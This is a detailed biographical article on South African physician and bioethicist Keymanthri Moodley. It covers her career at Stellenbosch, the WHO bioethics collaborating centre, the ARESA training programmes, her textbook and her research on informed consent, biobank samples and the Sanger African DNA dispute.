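# Keymanthri Moodley: a professional biography of the South African physician and bioethicist

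## Medical training, bioethics qualifications and career at Stellenbosch

Keymanthri Moodley is a South African family physician and a specialist in bioethics, the study of moral questions in medicine, health care and health research. She is an emeritus professor at Stellenbosch University and, since 2017, an adjunct professor of social medicine at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill. In 2003 she opened a small bioethics unit at Stellenbosch's medical school, on the Tygerberg campus in Cape Town. She ran the unit for more than twenty years, during which it became the first African institution to join the World Health Organization's network of partner centres in bioethics.

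Much of the research Moodley has worked on involves African patients, foreign funders and overseas laboratories. Someone close to the patients has to judge whether such projects treat them fairly, and few South African academics were trained to do this when she started out. She helped train people who now do this work, through a programme called ARESA and a textbook for medical students. She also asked patients and researchers what they thought about storing and exporting blood samples, and from 2021 she asked the same questions about health data and artificial intelligence (AI) in a project called REDSSA. In *AI in healthcare should promote human well-being and safety*, Basson (2022) reports on a lecture in which Moodley accepted that AI has a role in public health emergencies but wanted laws and public engagement to accompany it.

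Most of the available information about the positions Moodley has held comes from Moodley herself, through a long CV, an inaugural lecture, and speaker biographies that closely follow the CV. WHO and her Stellenbosch colleagues have written about some of the same events, and their accounts are better evidence.

### Durban and the move to family medicine

Moodley grew up in Durban under apartheid. The Group Areas Act of 1950 confined her family to an "Indian" area, she went to Indian schools, and she trained at the University of Natal's medical school for black students. In her inaugural lecture as a full professor, *The Tragedy of the Commons*, Moodley (2016) describes this background and the two career decisions that followed from it. She received her medical degree in 1988, with distinctions in paediatrics and psychiatry.

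According to her 2018 *Curriculum Vitae*, Moodley did an internship at RK Khan Hospital in Durban in 1989. She then spent three years as a registrar (a doctor in specialist training) in internal medicine, first at RK Khan and then at King Edward VIII Hospital, where she treated patients with HIV, tuberculosis, heart disease and many other conditions.

Moodley did not finish her training in internal medicine. In the lecture she recalls "long, inhumane hours" and patients on floor beds, and calls the choice between internal medicine and raising a family her first ethical dilemma. Most specialist training was full time and inflexible, but family medicine offered part-time posts. In 1993 she moved to the Western Cape, where she worked as a locum in private practice and trained part time at Stellenbosch. Some years later she co-wrote a journal article on the constraints facing women doctors in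 private family practice in the province.

In 1995 Moodley became a fellow of the College of Family Physicians of South Africa and won the Claude Leon Harris medal for her performance in its national examination. She completed a master's degree in family medicine, cum laude, in 1996. From 1997 to 2003 she held a joint post as a lecturer at Stellenbosch and a family physician at Bishop Lavis Day Hospital, a public hospital in Cape Town. By her account, the workload there was 40 patients in a four-hour session, or six minutes each, in addition to supervising registrars and senior students.

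Family medicine also shaped her approach to ethics. Her teachers considered patients in the context of their families and circumstances, and they expected doctors to be comfortable with uncertainty. She later applied this thinking to HIV, where she believed medical science had been "necessary but not sufficient" to end the epidemic.

### From the clinic to applied ethics

Moodley came to ethics through teaching. Visagie (2019), in *Centre for Medical Ethics and Law celebrates 15 years*, quotes her recollection that in 1997 she had to teach bioethics to medical students and worried that she did not know enough about it. Stellenbosch had a new master's programme in applied ethics, started in 1996 by Anton van Niekerk, the philosopher who had founded the university's Centre for Applied Ethics in 1990. While working, Moodley completed the MPhil, cum laude, in 1999 and a doctorate in applied ethics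 in 2004.

In 1999 she also began to run clinical trials as a principal investigator, the person responsible for how a trial is conducted. Informed consent and research ethics committees, two safeguards that govern such trials, recur throughout her career. Informed consent is agreement to treatment or research, given freely by someone who understands what it involves, so it protects patients only as far as they have understood the explanation. A research ethics committee must approve research on people before it starts, and it can stop a bad study before researchers ask anyone for consent, provided its members know what to look for.

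As a doctor, Moodley was responsible for clinical trials, and she also sat on the university's research ethics committee for more than a decade and served for a time as vice-chair of its committee for clinical trials. She taught colleagues Good Clinical Practice, the international standard for running trials. Her publications reflect both roles. She co-authored a 2014 paper on a randomised trial of pneumococcal vaccines in elderly adults and was the sole author of a 2008 article on litigation in clinical trials from the investigator's point of view.

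In 2001 Moodley went to Columbia University in New York on a fellowship from the Fogarty International Center, the part of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) that supports research training abroad. She enrolled for a master's degree in epidemiology, with coursework in the ethics of HIV. After the attacks of 11 September her family could not join her as planned, and she went home in December after one semester, without completing the degree. According to Visagie, what Moodley had seen at Columbia encouraged her to propose a bioethics centre to her own faculty.

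### The Bioethics Unit and its later names

The faculty's managers were not persuaded at first, but outside pressure changed their minds. South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which investigated apartheid-era abuses, had shown the public how doctors had misused medicine. The Health Professions Council of South Africa, the profession's regulator, then began to press universities to teach bioethics. The faculty then asked Moodley to write a curriculum that would satisfy the new rules. It approved ethics as a substantial part of the undergraduate medical degree in 2002 and gave her an office in 2003.

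Moodley calls the decision whether to teach bioethics at Stellenbosch her second major ethical dilemma. Hendrik Verwoerd, the politician most closely associated with the design of apartheid, had studied there, and the university had become, in her words, "an icon of Apartheid". She decided that succeeding there would answer Verwoerd's claims about what people of colour could do. In an early lecture on justice, she showed students Aristotle's maxim that one should treat equals equally and unequals unequally. Some were visibly relieved and took it as a justification for discrimination under apartheid. She replied with a reading that counts against apartheid: people are equal, but circumstances beyond their control can put them at a disadvantage, which calls for extra protection and some means of restoring equality.

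Moodley writes in her CV that she established the Unit. According to Stellenbosch University's *Centre for Applied Ethics Annual Report 2023*, van Niekerk "helped to establish" it in 2003 as the Tygerberg division of his own centre's bioethics unit, and it later became independent under Moodley's directorship. The two accounts are broadly compatible, since Moodley's CV gives her 2003 title as head of the "Tygerberg Division" of the Bioethics Unit, under both the Centre for Applied Ethics and the medical faculty. The Unit therefore began as a medical-campus branch of an existing philosophy centre, and Moodley led it from the start. Van Niekerk continued to teach ethics to medical students and sat on the board of the later Centre.

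At first the Unit taught only undergraduates, and Moodley had one part-time administrative assistant. Short courses for researchers and postgraduates came later. She had to find money for each, which by her own account pushed her into an entrepreneurial role she had not expected. She became an associate professor in 2005. In 2011 the Unit became the Centre for Medical Ethics and Law, within the Department of Medicine, and won the NIH grant that paid for ARESA. By 2018 Moodley was managing four international grants worth a total of about 41 million rand, with 33 part-time lecturers and still only a few permanent staff.

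She became a full professor in January 2015. That year she also completed an executive MBA at the University of Cape Town, with a dissertation on the role of governance in building trust in South African biobanks, which are collections of human samples, such as blood or tissue, that researchers keep with linked data. She was already publishing on the ethics of biobanks, and the business degree let her examine how trust depends on the way an institution is run as well as on patient consent.

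The exact date of the last name change is unclear. Stellenbosch University's *Newsletter* (2023), which covers January to June of that year, still uses "Centre", but in November 2023 DS-I Africa, a consortium of health data-science projects, introduced Moodley as head of the Division of Medical Ethics and Law. Neither source gives a reason for the change. Teaching continued as before and had grown to a large scale. In the first half of 2023, the Centre taught ethics to nearly 900 medical students in three different years of the degree.

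### A WHO Collaborating Centre

The clearest outside recognition of this work came from WHO. WHO describes its collaborating centres as national institutions that its Director-General designates to support its programmes as a network. An institution cannot nominate itself, but WHO may propose a designation after at least two years of successful joint work. The designation typically lasts four years and includes an agreed list of tasks.

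The bioethics network dates from 2009 and had no African member until WHO designated the Stellenbosch Centre in April 2015. The other six members were in Toronto, New York, Zurich, Miami, Melbourne and Singapore. According to Stellenbosch University's *Collaborations* page, Andreas Reis of WHO explained at the ceremony on 20 April that the centres have to support countries and regions as well as WHO. Stellenbosch and WHO had already agreed a three-year work plan, and the Centre's research agenda covered HIV prevention, treatment and cure, the governance of biobanks, neuroethics and the ethics of health research. Van Niekerk, a member of the Centre's board, said that WHO could not have made a better choice.

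The network's own progress report (WHO, 2022) lists 13 centres at the end of 2021. Stellenbosch was the only one in the African Region, and Moodley was its director. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the Centre joined a WHO subcommittee that was updating guidance on the emergency use of unproven treatments. With WHO support, it interviewed 20 people in depth about how South African research ethics committees had coped with reviewing pandemic studies. Moodley and her team hosted the network's annual meeting in December 2021.

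The designation gave the Centre a regular part in preparing WHO guidance, though no authority over anyone, and made one department in Cape Town the network's only member for all of Africa. WHO renewed it in 2019 (Broad Institute biography, *Keymanthri Moodley*) and again in 2023, when Stellenbosch was still the only bioethics centre of this kind in Africa.

### National and international appointments

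Moodley has sat on many committees, and those that make rules or approve studies matter most for her influence on research ethics.

South Africa's Minister of Health appointed Moodley to the National Health Research Ethics Council, where she gives her term as 2010 to 2012. The Council is the country's highest policymaking body for research ethics, and its decisions affect every research ethics committee in South Africa. The Ministry also appointed her to the board of the South African Medical Research Council, where she served on the audit and risk committee. Her CV gives both 2010 and 2011 as the start of her board appointment and lists a second term from 2013. From November 2016 to February 2018 she chaired the Medical Research Council's research ethics committee, which approves or refuses individual studies.

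In 2014, WHO appointed her to a working group on Ebola vaccines under its main advisory body on immunisation. West Africa was in the middle of the largest Ebola epidemic on record and no vaccine was licensed, so it was urgent to decide who should receive an experimental one and on what terms. She had already been a member of a WHO group on vaccination in humanitarian crises, and in 2013 she was first author of an article on the ethics of such programmes in WHO's *Bulletin*.

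Moodley's own account is the evidence for her roles on the Council, at the Medical Research Council and in the Ebola group, and biographies that mention them draw on it. There is no particular reason to doubt it, and in a public lecture she thanked the minister by name for the first two. Committee membership is good evidence of her standing, but only weak evidence that she influenced any particular decision.

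### Stepping down as head

Moodley headed the Division in June 2024, when Stellenbosch University (2024) announced that she and Kevin Behrens of the University of the Witwatersrand would be among the hosts of the World Congress of Bioethics in Johannesburg in July 2026, the first to be held in Africa. DS-I Africa still introduced her as the Division's head that November. For a webinar on 25 November 2025, the biography in *Keymanthri Moodley*, from the international federation of pharmaceutical manufacturers (IFPMA), described her as an emeritus professor.

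She therefore left the post between those two dates, after at least 21 years in charge. No announcement of the exact date has turned up, nor has the name of a permanent successor. Stellenbosch University's *Our Team* page no longer lists Moodley, and it names Vernon Louw, a specialist in blood diseases, as acting head of the Division. Louw has also headed the whole Department of Medicine since February 2025.

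She continued her WHO work after her headship ended. In November 2025 she was co-chairing a working group writing guidelines for clinical ethics consultation, the advice hospitals offer when staff, patients and families face a hard decision about care. She was also still a member of WHO's expert group on AI.

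## Training research ethics committees and editing a South African textbook

When Moodley opened the Bioethics Unit in 2003, no one had published data on whether South Africa's research ethics committees met the national rules on membership. That year she interviewed the chairs of 12 committees, and the committees' administrative officers answered a questionnaire about members, workload and money. *Health Research Ethics Committees in South Africa 12 years into democracy* (Moodley and Myer, 2007) reported the results. Nine of the committees served universities or the Medical Research Council, and three were private and mainly reviewed trials for industry. The survey left out the smaller committees at vocational colleges, many of which were about to merge.

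### The committees in 2003

The typical committee had 16 members. On average, 63% were men and 62% were white, in a country with a large black majority. Health scientists and clinicians held 56% of seats, and community representatives held only 8%. Even that 8% overstated community representation, because the committees counted priests, a retired headmaster, local business people and an ethicist with a doctorate as community representatives. Moodley and Myer objected that such people could not easily judge whether a participant with little schooling would understand an information leaflet. The national guideline added to the confusion by saying only that lay members should "preferably" come from the community under study. Moodley and Myer wanted a quarter of the seats for lay members and another quarter for community members, so that committees would not have only one or two community members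 among many scientists.

At two institutions every committee member had some training in research ethics, and at others nobody had any. On average, 54% of members had been trained, mostly in workshops on Good Clinical Practice. This compared well with the United States, where an earlier survey had found that on three-quarters of committees only a fifth of members had such training. Moodley and Myer worried more about the gap between rich and poor institutions within South Africa. Committees could charge companies about R2,700 to review a trial and spend the income on training, but the institutions with the least training charged much less or nothing.

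New national guidelines risked widening this gap. They allowed "level 1" committees to review only research with minimal risk, while "level 2" committees could review anything, including drug trials. The guidelines encouraged level 1 committees to move up within five years but did not specify who would pay for the training. Moodley and Myer expected some historically disadvantaged institutions to start at level 1. These institutions already did little research, and they would lose the larger studies that bring in money. Accreditation would then unintentionally "perpetuate the injustices of apartheid". This was a forecast, because the fieldwork predated the guidelines.

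Moodley and Myer called their assessment of how the committees worked superficial. They did not examine any decisions. The six committees with rejection records for 2002 turned down an average of 4.5% of applications. The survey could not show whether this reflected good applications or lax reviewing.

### Ethics for medical students

Moodley's other paper from that year, *Teaching medical ethics to undergraduate students in post-apartheid South Africa, 2003–2006*, described the first years of Stellenbosch's ethics programme. She considered the programme one of the most comprehensive in the country but wanted more teaching time, with ethics taught within the other subjects and across successive years of the degree. She also argued that all South African medical schools should share a core curriculum.

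Stellenbosch University has since done at least part of this. It lists ethics teaching in four years of the medical degree, and the largest block is a three-week module in the fifth year. According to the university's *Undergraduate Education* page, about 280 students attend lectures by ethicists, clinicians and lawyers in the first week and discuss cases in the afternoons. They also split into 16 groups, each of which works on one topic, such as blood transfusion for Jehovah's Witnesses. This large compulsory course relies heavily on tutors who are part-time volunteers.

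### An online refresher course

Moodley's first sizeable training grant paid for an online refresher in Good Clinical Practice, which she called Enhancing Research Ethics Capacity and Compliance in Africa (ERECCA). The grant came from the European and Developing Countries Clinical Trials Partnership (EDCTP). EDCTP records list her as coordinator of a project that ran from August 2006 to November 2008. Moodley gives the grant's value as 70,000 euros, about R700,000 at the time.

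ERECCA continued for many years after its grant ended. Stellenbosch University's *Division of Medical Ethics and Law* page lists it as a monthly short course worth 12 professional-development points, ten of them in ethics. South African health professionals need 30 points a year, at least five of them in ethics, human rights and medical law. One ERECCA course provides twice the required ethics points, so doctors have a reason to enrol with or without foreign funding. The course is a refresher on the rules for running trials, but committee members also have to decide whether a contested study should go ahead.

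### ARESA

Moodley led ARESA, a far more ambitious program, with Stuart Rennie, a philosopher at the University of North Carolina (UNC). The Fogarty International Center provided about R17 million from 2011. ARESA succeeded IRENSA, a Cape Town diploma that Benatar (2007), in *Research Ethics Committees in Africa*, describes as a course for mid-career professionals who could not leave work to study full time. IRENSA taught them in three intensive two-week blocks, and ARESA kept that format.

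Moodley and Rennie introduced the programme in *Advancing Research Ethics Training in Southern Africa* (2011), where they relied on the 2003 survey and a recent controversy. The SAPIT trial in South Africa had tested when patients with both tuberculosis and HIV should start antiretroviral drugs. A commentary in the *Hastings Center Report*, a bioethics journal, argued that the study should not have been done. Moodley and Rennie called this "a damning indictment" of the researchers and of the committee that had approved the trial. The survey is the stronger argument for ARESA, because one disputed approval is weak evidence of how committees usually perform.

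Each year ARESA trained ten experienced researchers, clinicians, academics and committee members from southern Africa. They earned a Postgraduate Diploma in Health Research Ethics in one year, attending each module in Stellenbosch. The first module covered the history and principles of research ethics, Western and African philosophy, health law and human rights. The next covered scientific method alongside ethics, since a badly designed trial exposes people to risk without producing useful knowledge. The last covered vulnerability, including research on genetics, cancer and infectious disease, and participants such as children, psychiatric patients and the elderly.

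Trainees also sat in on committee meetings, practised reviewing research protocols and completed a project with a mentor. Moodley lists some practical projects among those she supervised. Geremew Tsegaye worked on operating procedures for biobanking at a committee in Ethiopia, and Jane Nabbuto analysed the decision letters that a Ugandan committee had sent to researchers. Alwyn Mwinga studied how trials in Lusaka, Zambia, worked with community advisory boards, the local groups that advise researchers. Grantome, a database of research grants, lists a 2015 article on this subject by Mwinga and Moodley among the programme's publications. ARESA's graduates wrote or co-wrote 16 peer-reviewed articles on research ethics, according to Essack, Ndebele and colleagues in *Health Research Ethics in Southern Africa* (2025).

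The grant also paid for activities that reached people outside the diploma, including a newsletter, an association for committee members and an annual seminar in Cape Town. Moodley and Rennie expected about 120 people at the first seminar in August 2012, and wanted committees that had worked in isolation to exchange ideas. The seminar continued after the grant ended, and in October 2022 its subject was big data and artificial intelligence in health research.

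### The 40 graduates

Several biographies credit Moodley or her department with the same 40 graduates. According to the UNC Center for Bioethics' *Stellenbosch Doctoral Grant* page, 40 mid-career professionals earned the diploma between 2011 and 2016. Moodley's 2018 CV calls them "postgraduate scholars". A later biography from Stellenbosch University lists 40 professionals from ten African countries separately from doctoral graduates and trainees. The number also matches the intake, since a biography from about 2015 on a UNC website gives 30 graduates after three years. The 40 therefore do not include the doctoral students or the people who took ERECCA or attended a seminar.

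Some graduates went on to train others. Walter Jaoko, a professor of medical microbiology at the University of Nairobi, earned the diploma with distinction and became an extraordinary professor at Stellenbosch in 2016. Stellenbosch University's *Supervisors* page lists him as a doctoral supervisor, and he co-supervised Francis Masiye, who received his PhD in March 2024. Shenuka Singh completed her diploma project, on policy for a small biobank, in 2015 and became the first PhD graduate of the leadership programme that followed ARESA. By 2023 she was running a writing retreat for the programme's later students.

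### The leadership programme

The diploma had no doctoral stage, so Moodley and Rennie sought to add one with a second Fogarty grant, which they won in 2017. Engelbrecht (2017), in *Ethics centre scoops coveted Fogarty grant*, values the grant at R16 million over five years, while Moodley's CV lists R14 million. Exchange rates may explain the difference. Stellenbosch and Johns Hopkins University were the only institutions to win this type of grant in the first round.

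The entry requirements were much stricter than for the diploma. Stellenbosch University's *ARESA Bioethics Leadership Program* page listed a degree in medicine or health sciences, a master's in bioethics or a related subject, and experience of qualitative research. Applicants' employers had to promise them study leave and help in building a career in bioethics. Partial scholarships covered the first year's tuition and the costs of visiting Cape Town for students who lived elsewhere. Over three to five years, students observed research and hospital ethics committees, spent time at UNC and wrote a dissertation. One of the first trainees, Nyanyukweni Pandeni Tshifugula, already held the Stellenbosch diploma.

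According to the UNC Center for Bioethics' *Congratulations to the Fall 2024 ARESA Program Graduates* (2024), the programme had produced five PhD graduates by November 2024: two from Malawi, two from South Africa and one from Uganda. Two more students were writing their dissertations. The two newest graduates were Tiwonge Mtande and Theresa Burgess. Mtande, an analyst for a research ethics committee in Malawi, wrote about cluster randomised trials, which assign whole groups such as villages or clinics to a treatment, so it can be hard to say whose consent researchers need. Burgess, an associate professor at the University of Cape Town, studied research during the COVID-19 pandemic. With her supervisors, Rennie and Moodley, she published *Key ethical issues encountered during COVID-19 research* (2023), which draws on the views of South African committees.

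The UNC announcement also calls Singh the first African to earn a PhD in bioethics from an African institution. Moodley earned her Stellenbosch doctorate earlier, and her CV describes it both as applied ethics and as bioethics. The claim can therefore be true only in a narrow sense, perhaps depending on the exact name of the degree.

### Evidence that the training worked

No known study compares how committees reviewed research before and after their members trained with ARESA. The fullest assessment is a review by Essack and colleagues of training that the Fogarty Center funded in the region between 2014 and 2024. Its 14 authors include Moodley, Rennie and leaders of the other programmes. They write that the training has improved the membership of committees, but for ARESA they report only outputs such as graduates, articles and newsletters. They recommend using the Fogarty Center's database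 to follow former trainees and determine the programmes' impact, so this work was still to be done in 2025.

They acknowledge that bringing ARESA students to Stellenbosch from across the region was complicated. Some arrived with weak skills in critical thinking and conceptual analysis, which staff found hard to improve in a short time, and supervisors had to put a lot of effort into these students' writing. Essack and colleagues suggest a two-year course with more remote teaching.

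Kass, Hyder and colleagues (2007), who had trained African professionals elsewhere, replied to Benatar by citing their own earlier study as evidence that training even a few people can change policy and practice at several institutions. They added that more teachers and more committees will never be enough to guarantee ethical research. The careers of Jaoko and Singh support the first claim, because they show that a single diploma graduate can go on to teach many others, but they don't show that any committee now catches problems it would once have missed.

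Repeating Moodley and Myer's survey could provide better evidence. They suggested doing so after five to ten years, but in December 2011 Moodley and Rennie still cited the 2003 data as the last review of South African committees. Comparing a committee's decision letters from before and after its members trained could also help, using the kind of material that Nabbuto analysed for her diploma. Jaoko co-wrote a 2016 article evaluating a tool for assessing how well research ethics committees function.

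### Dependence on American money

In 2018 Moodley was managing four international grants, all from the NIH. ARESA and the leadership programme accounted for about three-quarters of their value, and the rest paid for research on HIV cures and genomics.

President Donald Trump had just announced plans to close the Fogarty Center when Stellenbosch won the grant for the leadership programme, and Moodley told Engelbrecht that they had been "particularly lucky". The grant had to be renewed every year, and she said that completing the full funding cycle was the biggest challenge. The NIH was still funding the programme in its fourth year, and students were still graduating in 2024. By then UNC was also asking the public for donations to support its bioethics teaching and mentoring.

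The diploma, by contrast, had a cumulative total of 40 in both 2017 and 2025, which suggests that it stopped producing graduates once the first grant ran out. Similarly, in Kinshasa, UNC had helped set up a master's degree in public health with a concentration in bioethics, but the school there closed that option in 2015 because it could not afford to continue without NIH support. Essack and colleagues recommend linking future grants to permanent academic posts at trainees' home institutions, so that trainees can keep using their expertise after the funding ends.

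### Three editions of a textbook

Moodley's textbook is for students and health professionals. She edited the first edition, *Medical Ethics, Law and Human Rights*, in 2011 with ten other South African experts, and an accompanying online course offered professional-development points. The second edition, in 2017, added African philosophy and updated the material on new medical technologies. The philosophy was a substantial addition for a South African book because Western bioethics often starts from the individual patient's right to decide, whereas many African philosophers start from a person's ties to family and community.

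The third edition has a new title, *Bioethics, Medical Law, and Human Rights* (Moodley, 2023), and 25 chapters. The publisher marks three as new: one on pandemics, one on climate change, and "Digital technologies and artificial intelligence in healthcare: ethical challenges". The AI chapter is in the last part of the book, with chapters on research ethics, genetics and biotechnology. The publisher's summary also mentions big data. Moodley was already studying these subjects through REDSSA when the edition appeared.

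The book teaches theory first and then applies it to cases from South African health care. Its opening part has a chapter on each of the four principles that dominate medical ethics, which are respect for a patient's autonomy, beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and justice. After chapters on human rights, law and professionalism, it ends with a method for resolving dilemmas. Students need all of this for topics such as Jehovah's Witnesses, which the fifth-year module covers. If an adult refuses a transfusion and may die without it, autonomy and beneficence conflict. If parents refuse one for a young child, the student also has to know what the law allows and what doctors owe to children.

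No independent review of any of the three editions has turned up. MedicalBrief's *Bioethics, medical law and human rights in healthcare* covers the third, but it is a sponsored editorial and repeats much of the publisher's description word for word.

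## Studies of consent, blood samples and African DNA

Moodley also studied the people whom ethics committees are meant to protect. For a study published in 2005, she went back to trial participants to find out what they had understood about the trial. Her later studies examined who controls the blood and DNA that researchers take away.

### What vaccine trial participants understood

The participants came from two disadvantaged South African communities and had taken part in influenza vaccine trials. Moodley and her colleagues Pather and Myer surveyed them 4 to 12 months after the trials ended, using a questionnaire about the purpose of the research, the right to leave, payment, and how the trials worked. The questionnaire was completed by 334 people, or 93% of the original trial sample. Their average age was 68, 69% were women, and the median level of schooling was grade 8.

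Participants generally remembered the trials well, but few understood randomisation or placebos. Randomisation means that chance decides who gets which treatment, so that the groups are comparable. Only 21% recalled that this had happened to them. A placebo is an inactive substance that researchers give to one group for comparison, and only 19% of people in the placebo-controlled study knew that it was inactive. Someone who does not understand randomisation may think that a doctor chose the injection to suit her, and someone who does not know that a placebo is inactive may believe she has protection against flu when she has none.

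Moodley, Pather and Myer concluded that informed consent in such communities "may often be inadequate". The delay makes their figures hard to interpret, however, because participants may have understood the trial when they agreed to it and forgotten the details within a year. Everyone in the study also came from disadvantaged communities, so it cannot show whether poverty or limited schooling caused the confusion.

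Other researchers later found similar gaps. *Informed consent for HIV cure research in South Africa* (2015) cites growing evidence that participants in South African trials, including HIV vaccine trials, lacked a basic understanding of the research. It attributes this partly to institutions using consent forms to protect themselves against lawsuits, which makes the forms harder to read.

### "It's my blood"

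A participant who has doubts about a vaccine trial can leave it, but researchers may keep her blood sample for years and use it for something nobody had thought of when she gave it. Before 2014, the only published South African research on participants' views of this was a study of 20 people at one site.

*It's my blood* (Moodley, Sibanda and colleagues, 2014) reported on interviews with 200 people already taking part in research. The interviews took place at six sites, four in the Western Cape and two in Pretoria, between September 2011 and June 2012. Of the 212 people approached, 94% agreed to an interview. The average age was 48, and 74% were women.

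| Participants' views | People (of 200) |
|---|---|
| Felt they had no choice about giving a sample | 41 |
| Were comfortable with storage | 155 |
| Wanted researchers to contact them before each reuse | 99 |
| Did not object to export | 151 |
| Strongly objected to export | 25 |
| Would mind if researchers made a profit | 79 |

The first row is the most worrying because a fifth of the 200 felt they had no say over the sample, although all had formally consented to the original research. One recalled, "They just said they have to take my blood."

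Interviewers explained that a research ethics committee could decide on participants' behalf whether their samples could be reused, but almost half still wanted researchers to ask them each time. In an earlier Ugandan study of 343 people, 95% were willing to leave the decision to a committee. Moodley and colleagues suggested that South African participants trusted the researchers they dealt with more than a committee. This was awkward for Moodley, who had just started ARESA to strengthen those committees.

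Far fewer people were worried about export. The 25 who objected made up 12.5% of the sample, although the article gives 10%. Some wanted their blood to stay in Africa, while others ruled out particular countries, including Zimbabwe, Somalia and Israel. In *Africa’s genetic material is still being misused*, Moodley (2020) later wrote that "many" participants had concerns about export, which overstates the proportion.

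Of the 79 people who would mind if their samples were used to make a profit, 34 wanted a share of it and the other 45 said they would be very unhappy. Moodley and colleagues concluded that participants felt they still owned their samples, while researchers regarded them as donations. Their main evidence was that participants kept saying "my blood" or "my child's blood", which is weak evidence that they believed they legally owned the samples. Moodley and colleagues called for more research on the question.

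The study's design may have made the results look better than they should. The lead investigators at each site had to give permission, and their teams approached participants first, so sites with poor consent practices could stay out. The interviews were in English or Afrikaans, the main home languages of only 55% of participants. The team could not compare participants' beliefs with their consent forms, so it could not check its suspicion that participants had unknowingly signed away any share of royalties.

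### One blood sample and three kinds of consent

Under specific consent, researchers may use leftover blood only for the purpose the donor agreed to. A woman in a tuberculosis study, for example, might agree to its use in that study or in research on tuberculosis. If another team wants to use it to study diabetes, someone has to find her and ask again.

With broad consent, a donor agrees once to unspecified future research. An ethics committee usually has to approve each new study, but researchers do not have to contact the donor again. This is the easiest model for researchers, and it is common in genomics, the study of people's complete DNA.

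Tiered consent gives participants a list of options. According to Nordling (2021), in *Give African research participants more say in genomic data, say scientists*, one tier might cover only the original study, another any research on the same disease, and a third any health research. Choosing the third is close to giving broad consent, but the participant has had the chance to refuse. Moodley would also let participants state their wishes about sharing benefits. The drawback is that the biobank has to track each person's choices and check every request against them.

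Moodley and colleagues thought the people they interviewed would find a tiered consent process more acceptable. They inferred this from the even split over reuse and did not report asking anyone to choose between the three models. In 2019 Moodley co-wrote a framework for using tiered consent in African genomic research.

### The people who handle the samples

*Stakeholder perspectives on the ethico-legal dimensions of biobanking in South Africa* (Singh and Moodley, 2021) covers the views of people who collect, store and study samples or review the research, rather than those of donors. Singh, who had trained with ARESA, and Moodley interviewed 25 researchers, clinicians, biobank staff, postgraduate students and committee members between January and August 2019, for 30 to 60 minutes each. They chose people involved in biobanking and asked them to suggest others.

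Even in this group, at least six people did not know there were different models of consent. Fewer than a third could explain what returning results to participants would involve. Nobody was sure what to do when a child whose parents had agreed to storage turned 18, by which time the family might be hard to trace.

Standards for handling samples also varied widely. Biobank staff described well-run facilities, while postgraduate students reported incomplete records and unclear tracking. Some students had to take samples from hospitals to university laboratories on public transport, and one mentioned HIV samples in glass bottles.

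One interviewee said that people who work with a sample "just see it as colourless liquid" and forget that it came from a person. Singh and Moodley argued that accountability weakens as a sample moves further from its donor, especially when researchers share it across borders. Their argument is plausible but rests on what a few people said about their colleagues.

Only one interviewee raised the sale of samples as an ethical problem, recalling rumours that Western researchers had sold samples from Malawi. Singh and Moodley found this lack of concern troubling. However, they had not asked about commercial use, and they finished the interviews two months before a dispute over African DNA reached the newspapers. They interviewed only 25 people, 18 of them at two universities, and did not include donors, funders or policymakers.

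### The Sanger Institute dispute

In October 2019 *The Times* of London reported whistleblowers' claims that the Wellcome Sanger Institute, a leading genome centre near Cambridge in England, had used hundreds of African DNA samples to develop commercial products without the donors' consent. According to Research Professional News' *Stellenbosch in touch with communities involved in Sanger DNA study*, Stellenbosch and other institutions had collected the samples, some from indigenous communities such as the Nama of southern Africa.

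The alleged product was a gene chip, which tests a DNA sample for many known variants at once. Thermo Fisher Scientific (2017), an American laboratory supplier, had announced the "commercial launch" of a chip it had developed with Sanger. The design drew on the genomes of 4,956 Africans, including Nama people. The announcement is good evidence that a company put such a chip on the market, but it lists the Nama genomes under Namibia and does not mention Stellenbosch, so it does not show whether the university's samples contributed to the chip.

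TimesLIVE's *Stellenbosch University demands return of DNA samples* (2019) reports that the university had already served notice on Sanger in March 2019 to return the samples and data. It also told Sanger to stop any commercial activity.

*When Research Collaboration and Equitable Partnerships Go Wrong*, a conference poster by Malherbe and Harriman, gives the university's version of how the samples reached Britain. Stellenbosch sent them to a US university under a material transfer agreement, a contract that limits what a recipient may do with samples. The agreement barred the US university from passing them on without Stellenbosch's written consent, but they went to a second US university and then to Sanger, both times without Stellenbosch's approval. Sanger offered to discuss sharing the benefits only after the whistleblowers came forward. Stellenbosch refused because the donors had agreed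 only to research and the university could not agree to commercial use on their behalf.

Malherbe worked for Stellenbosch, and Moodley's account differs on whether Sanger should have had the samples at all. Singh and Moodley write that the agreement with the US university included the transfer to Sanger for genome analysis. They say the dispute is about Sanger allegedly then sharing the samples with another party to make gene chips.

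The Wellcome Sanger Institute denied the allegations in *Sanger Institute refutes allegations of misuse of African DNA data*. In it, a spokesperson said that someone then working at the institute had made a commercial proposal, which the institute did not pursue. Sanger said it had not commercialised any products based on the research and would receive no income from it. Both this and Thermo Fisher's announcement could be true if the company sold the chip and Sanger earned nothing.

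Sanger also cited two reviews. In 2018, after whistleblowers complained about its director and other senior staff, it appointed a barrister, Thomas Kibling, to investigate. The Wellcome Sanger Institute's *Result of independent investigation into whistleblowing allegations released* (2018) reports that he did not uphold any of the allegations, including one of wrongful commercial exploitation of scientific work. But he found that the institute needed to improve its procedures, and the director apologised for failures in managing people. Intellectual property lawyers later concluded that Sanger had not broken a contract or infringed anyone's intellectual property. Sanger's description of their review does not mention whether donors had agreed to commercial use, which was Stellenbosch's main objection.

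Reports from the same week differ on what Stellenbosch got back. TimesLIVE reported that the university had received neither samples nor data. Research Professional News quoted a Stellenbosch official as saying that, to the best of the university's knowledge, "all remaining" samples were back, and that the data were on their way.

Researchers can check consent before they build a chip, as another African project did. H3Africa, a genomics programme with US and British funding, sequenced 350 samples to design its own chip. According to its *Frequently asked questions*, it chose only samples whose consent terms did not prohibit for-profit use.

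### Whether POPIA would prevent a recurrence

Moodley and Kleinsmidt discussed the dispute in *Developing World Bioethics* (2021) and asked whether South Africa's Protection of Personal Information Act (POPIA) would be enough to prevent a recurrence. The act took effect in July 2020, with a one-year grace period for compliance.

Moodley had already argued that existing laws and research governance had failed to protect participants. South African rules required informed consent and a signed agreement before samples or data went to another institution, but researchers did not always comply. By her reasoning, a new law would help only if institutions enforced it. She also thought that vague language in broad consent could hide commercial use. She favoured tiered consent, agreements in place before any transfer, and community members on ethics committees to check that consent forms explained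 commercial use clearly.

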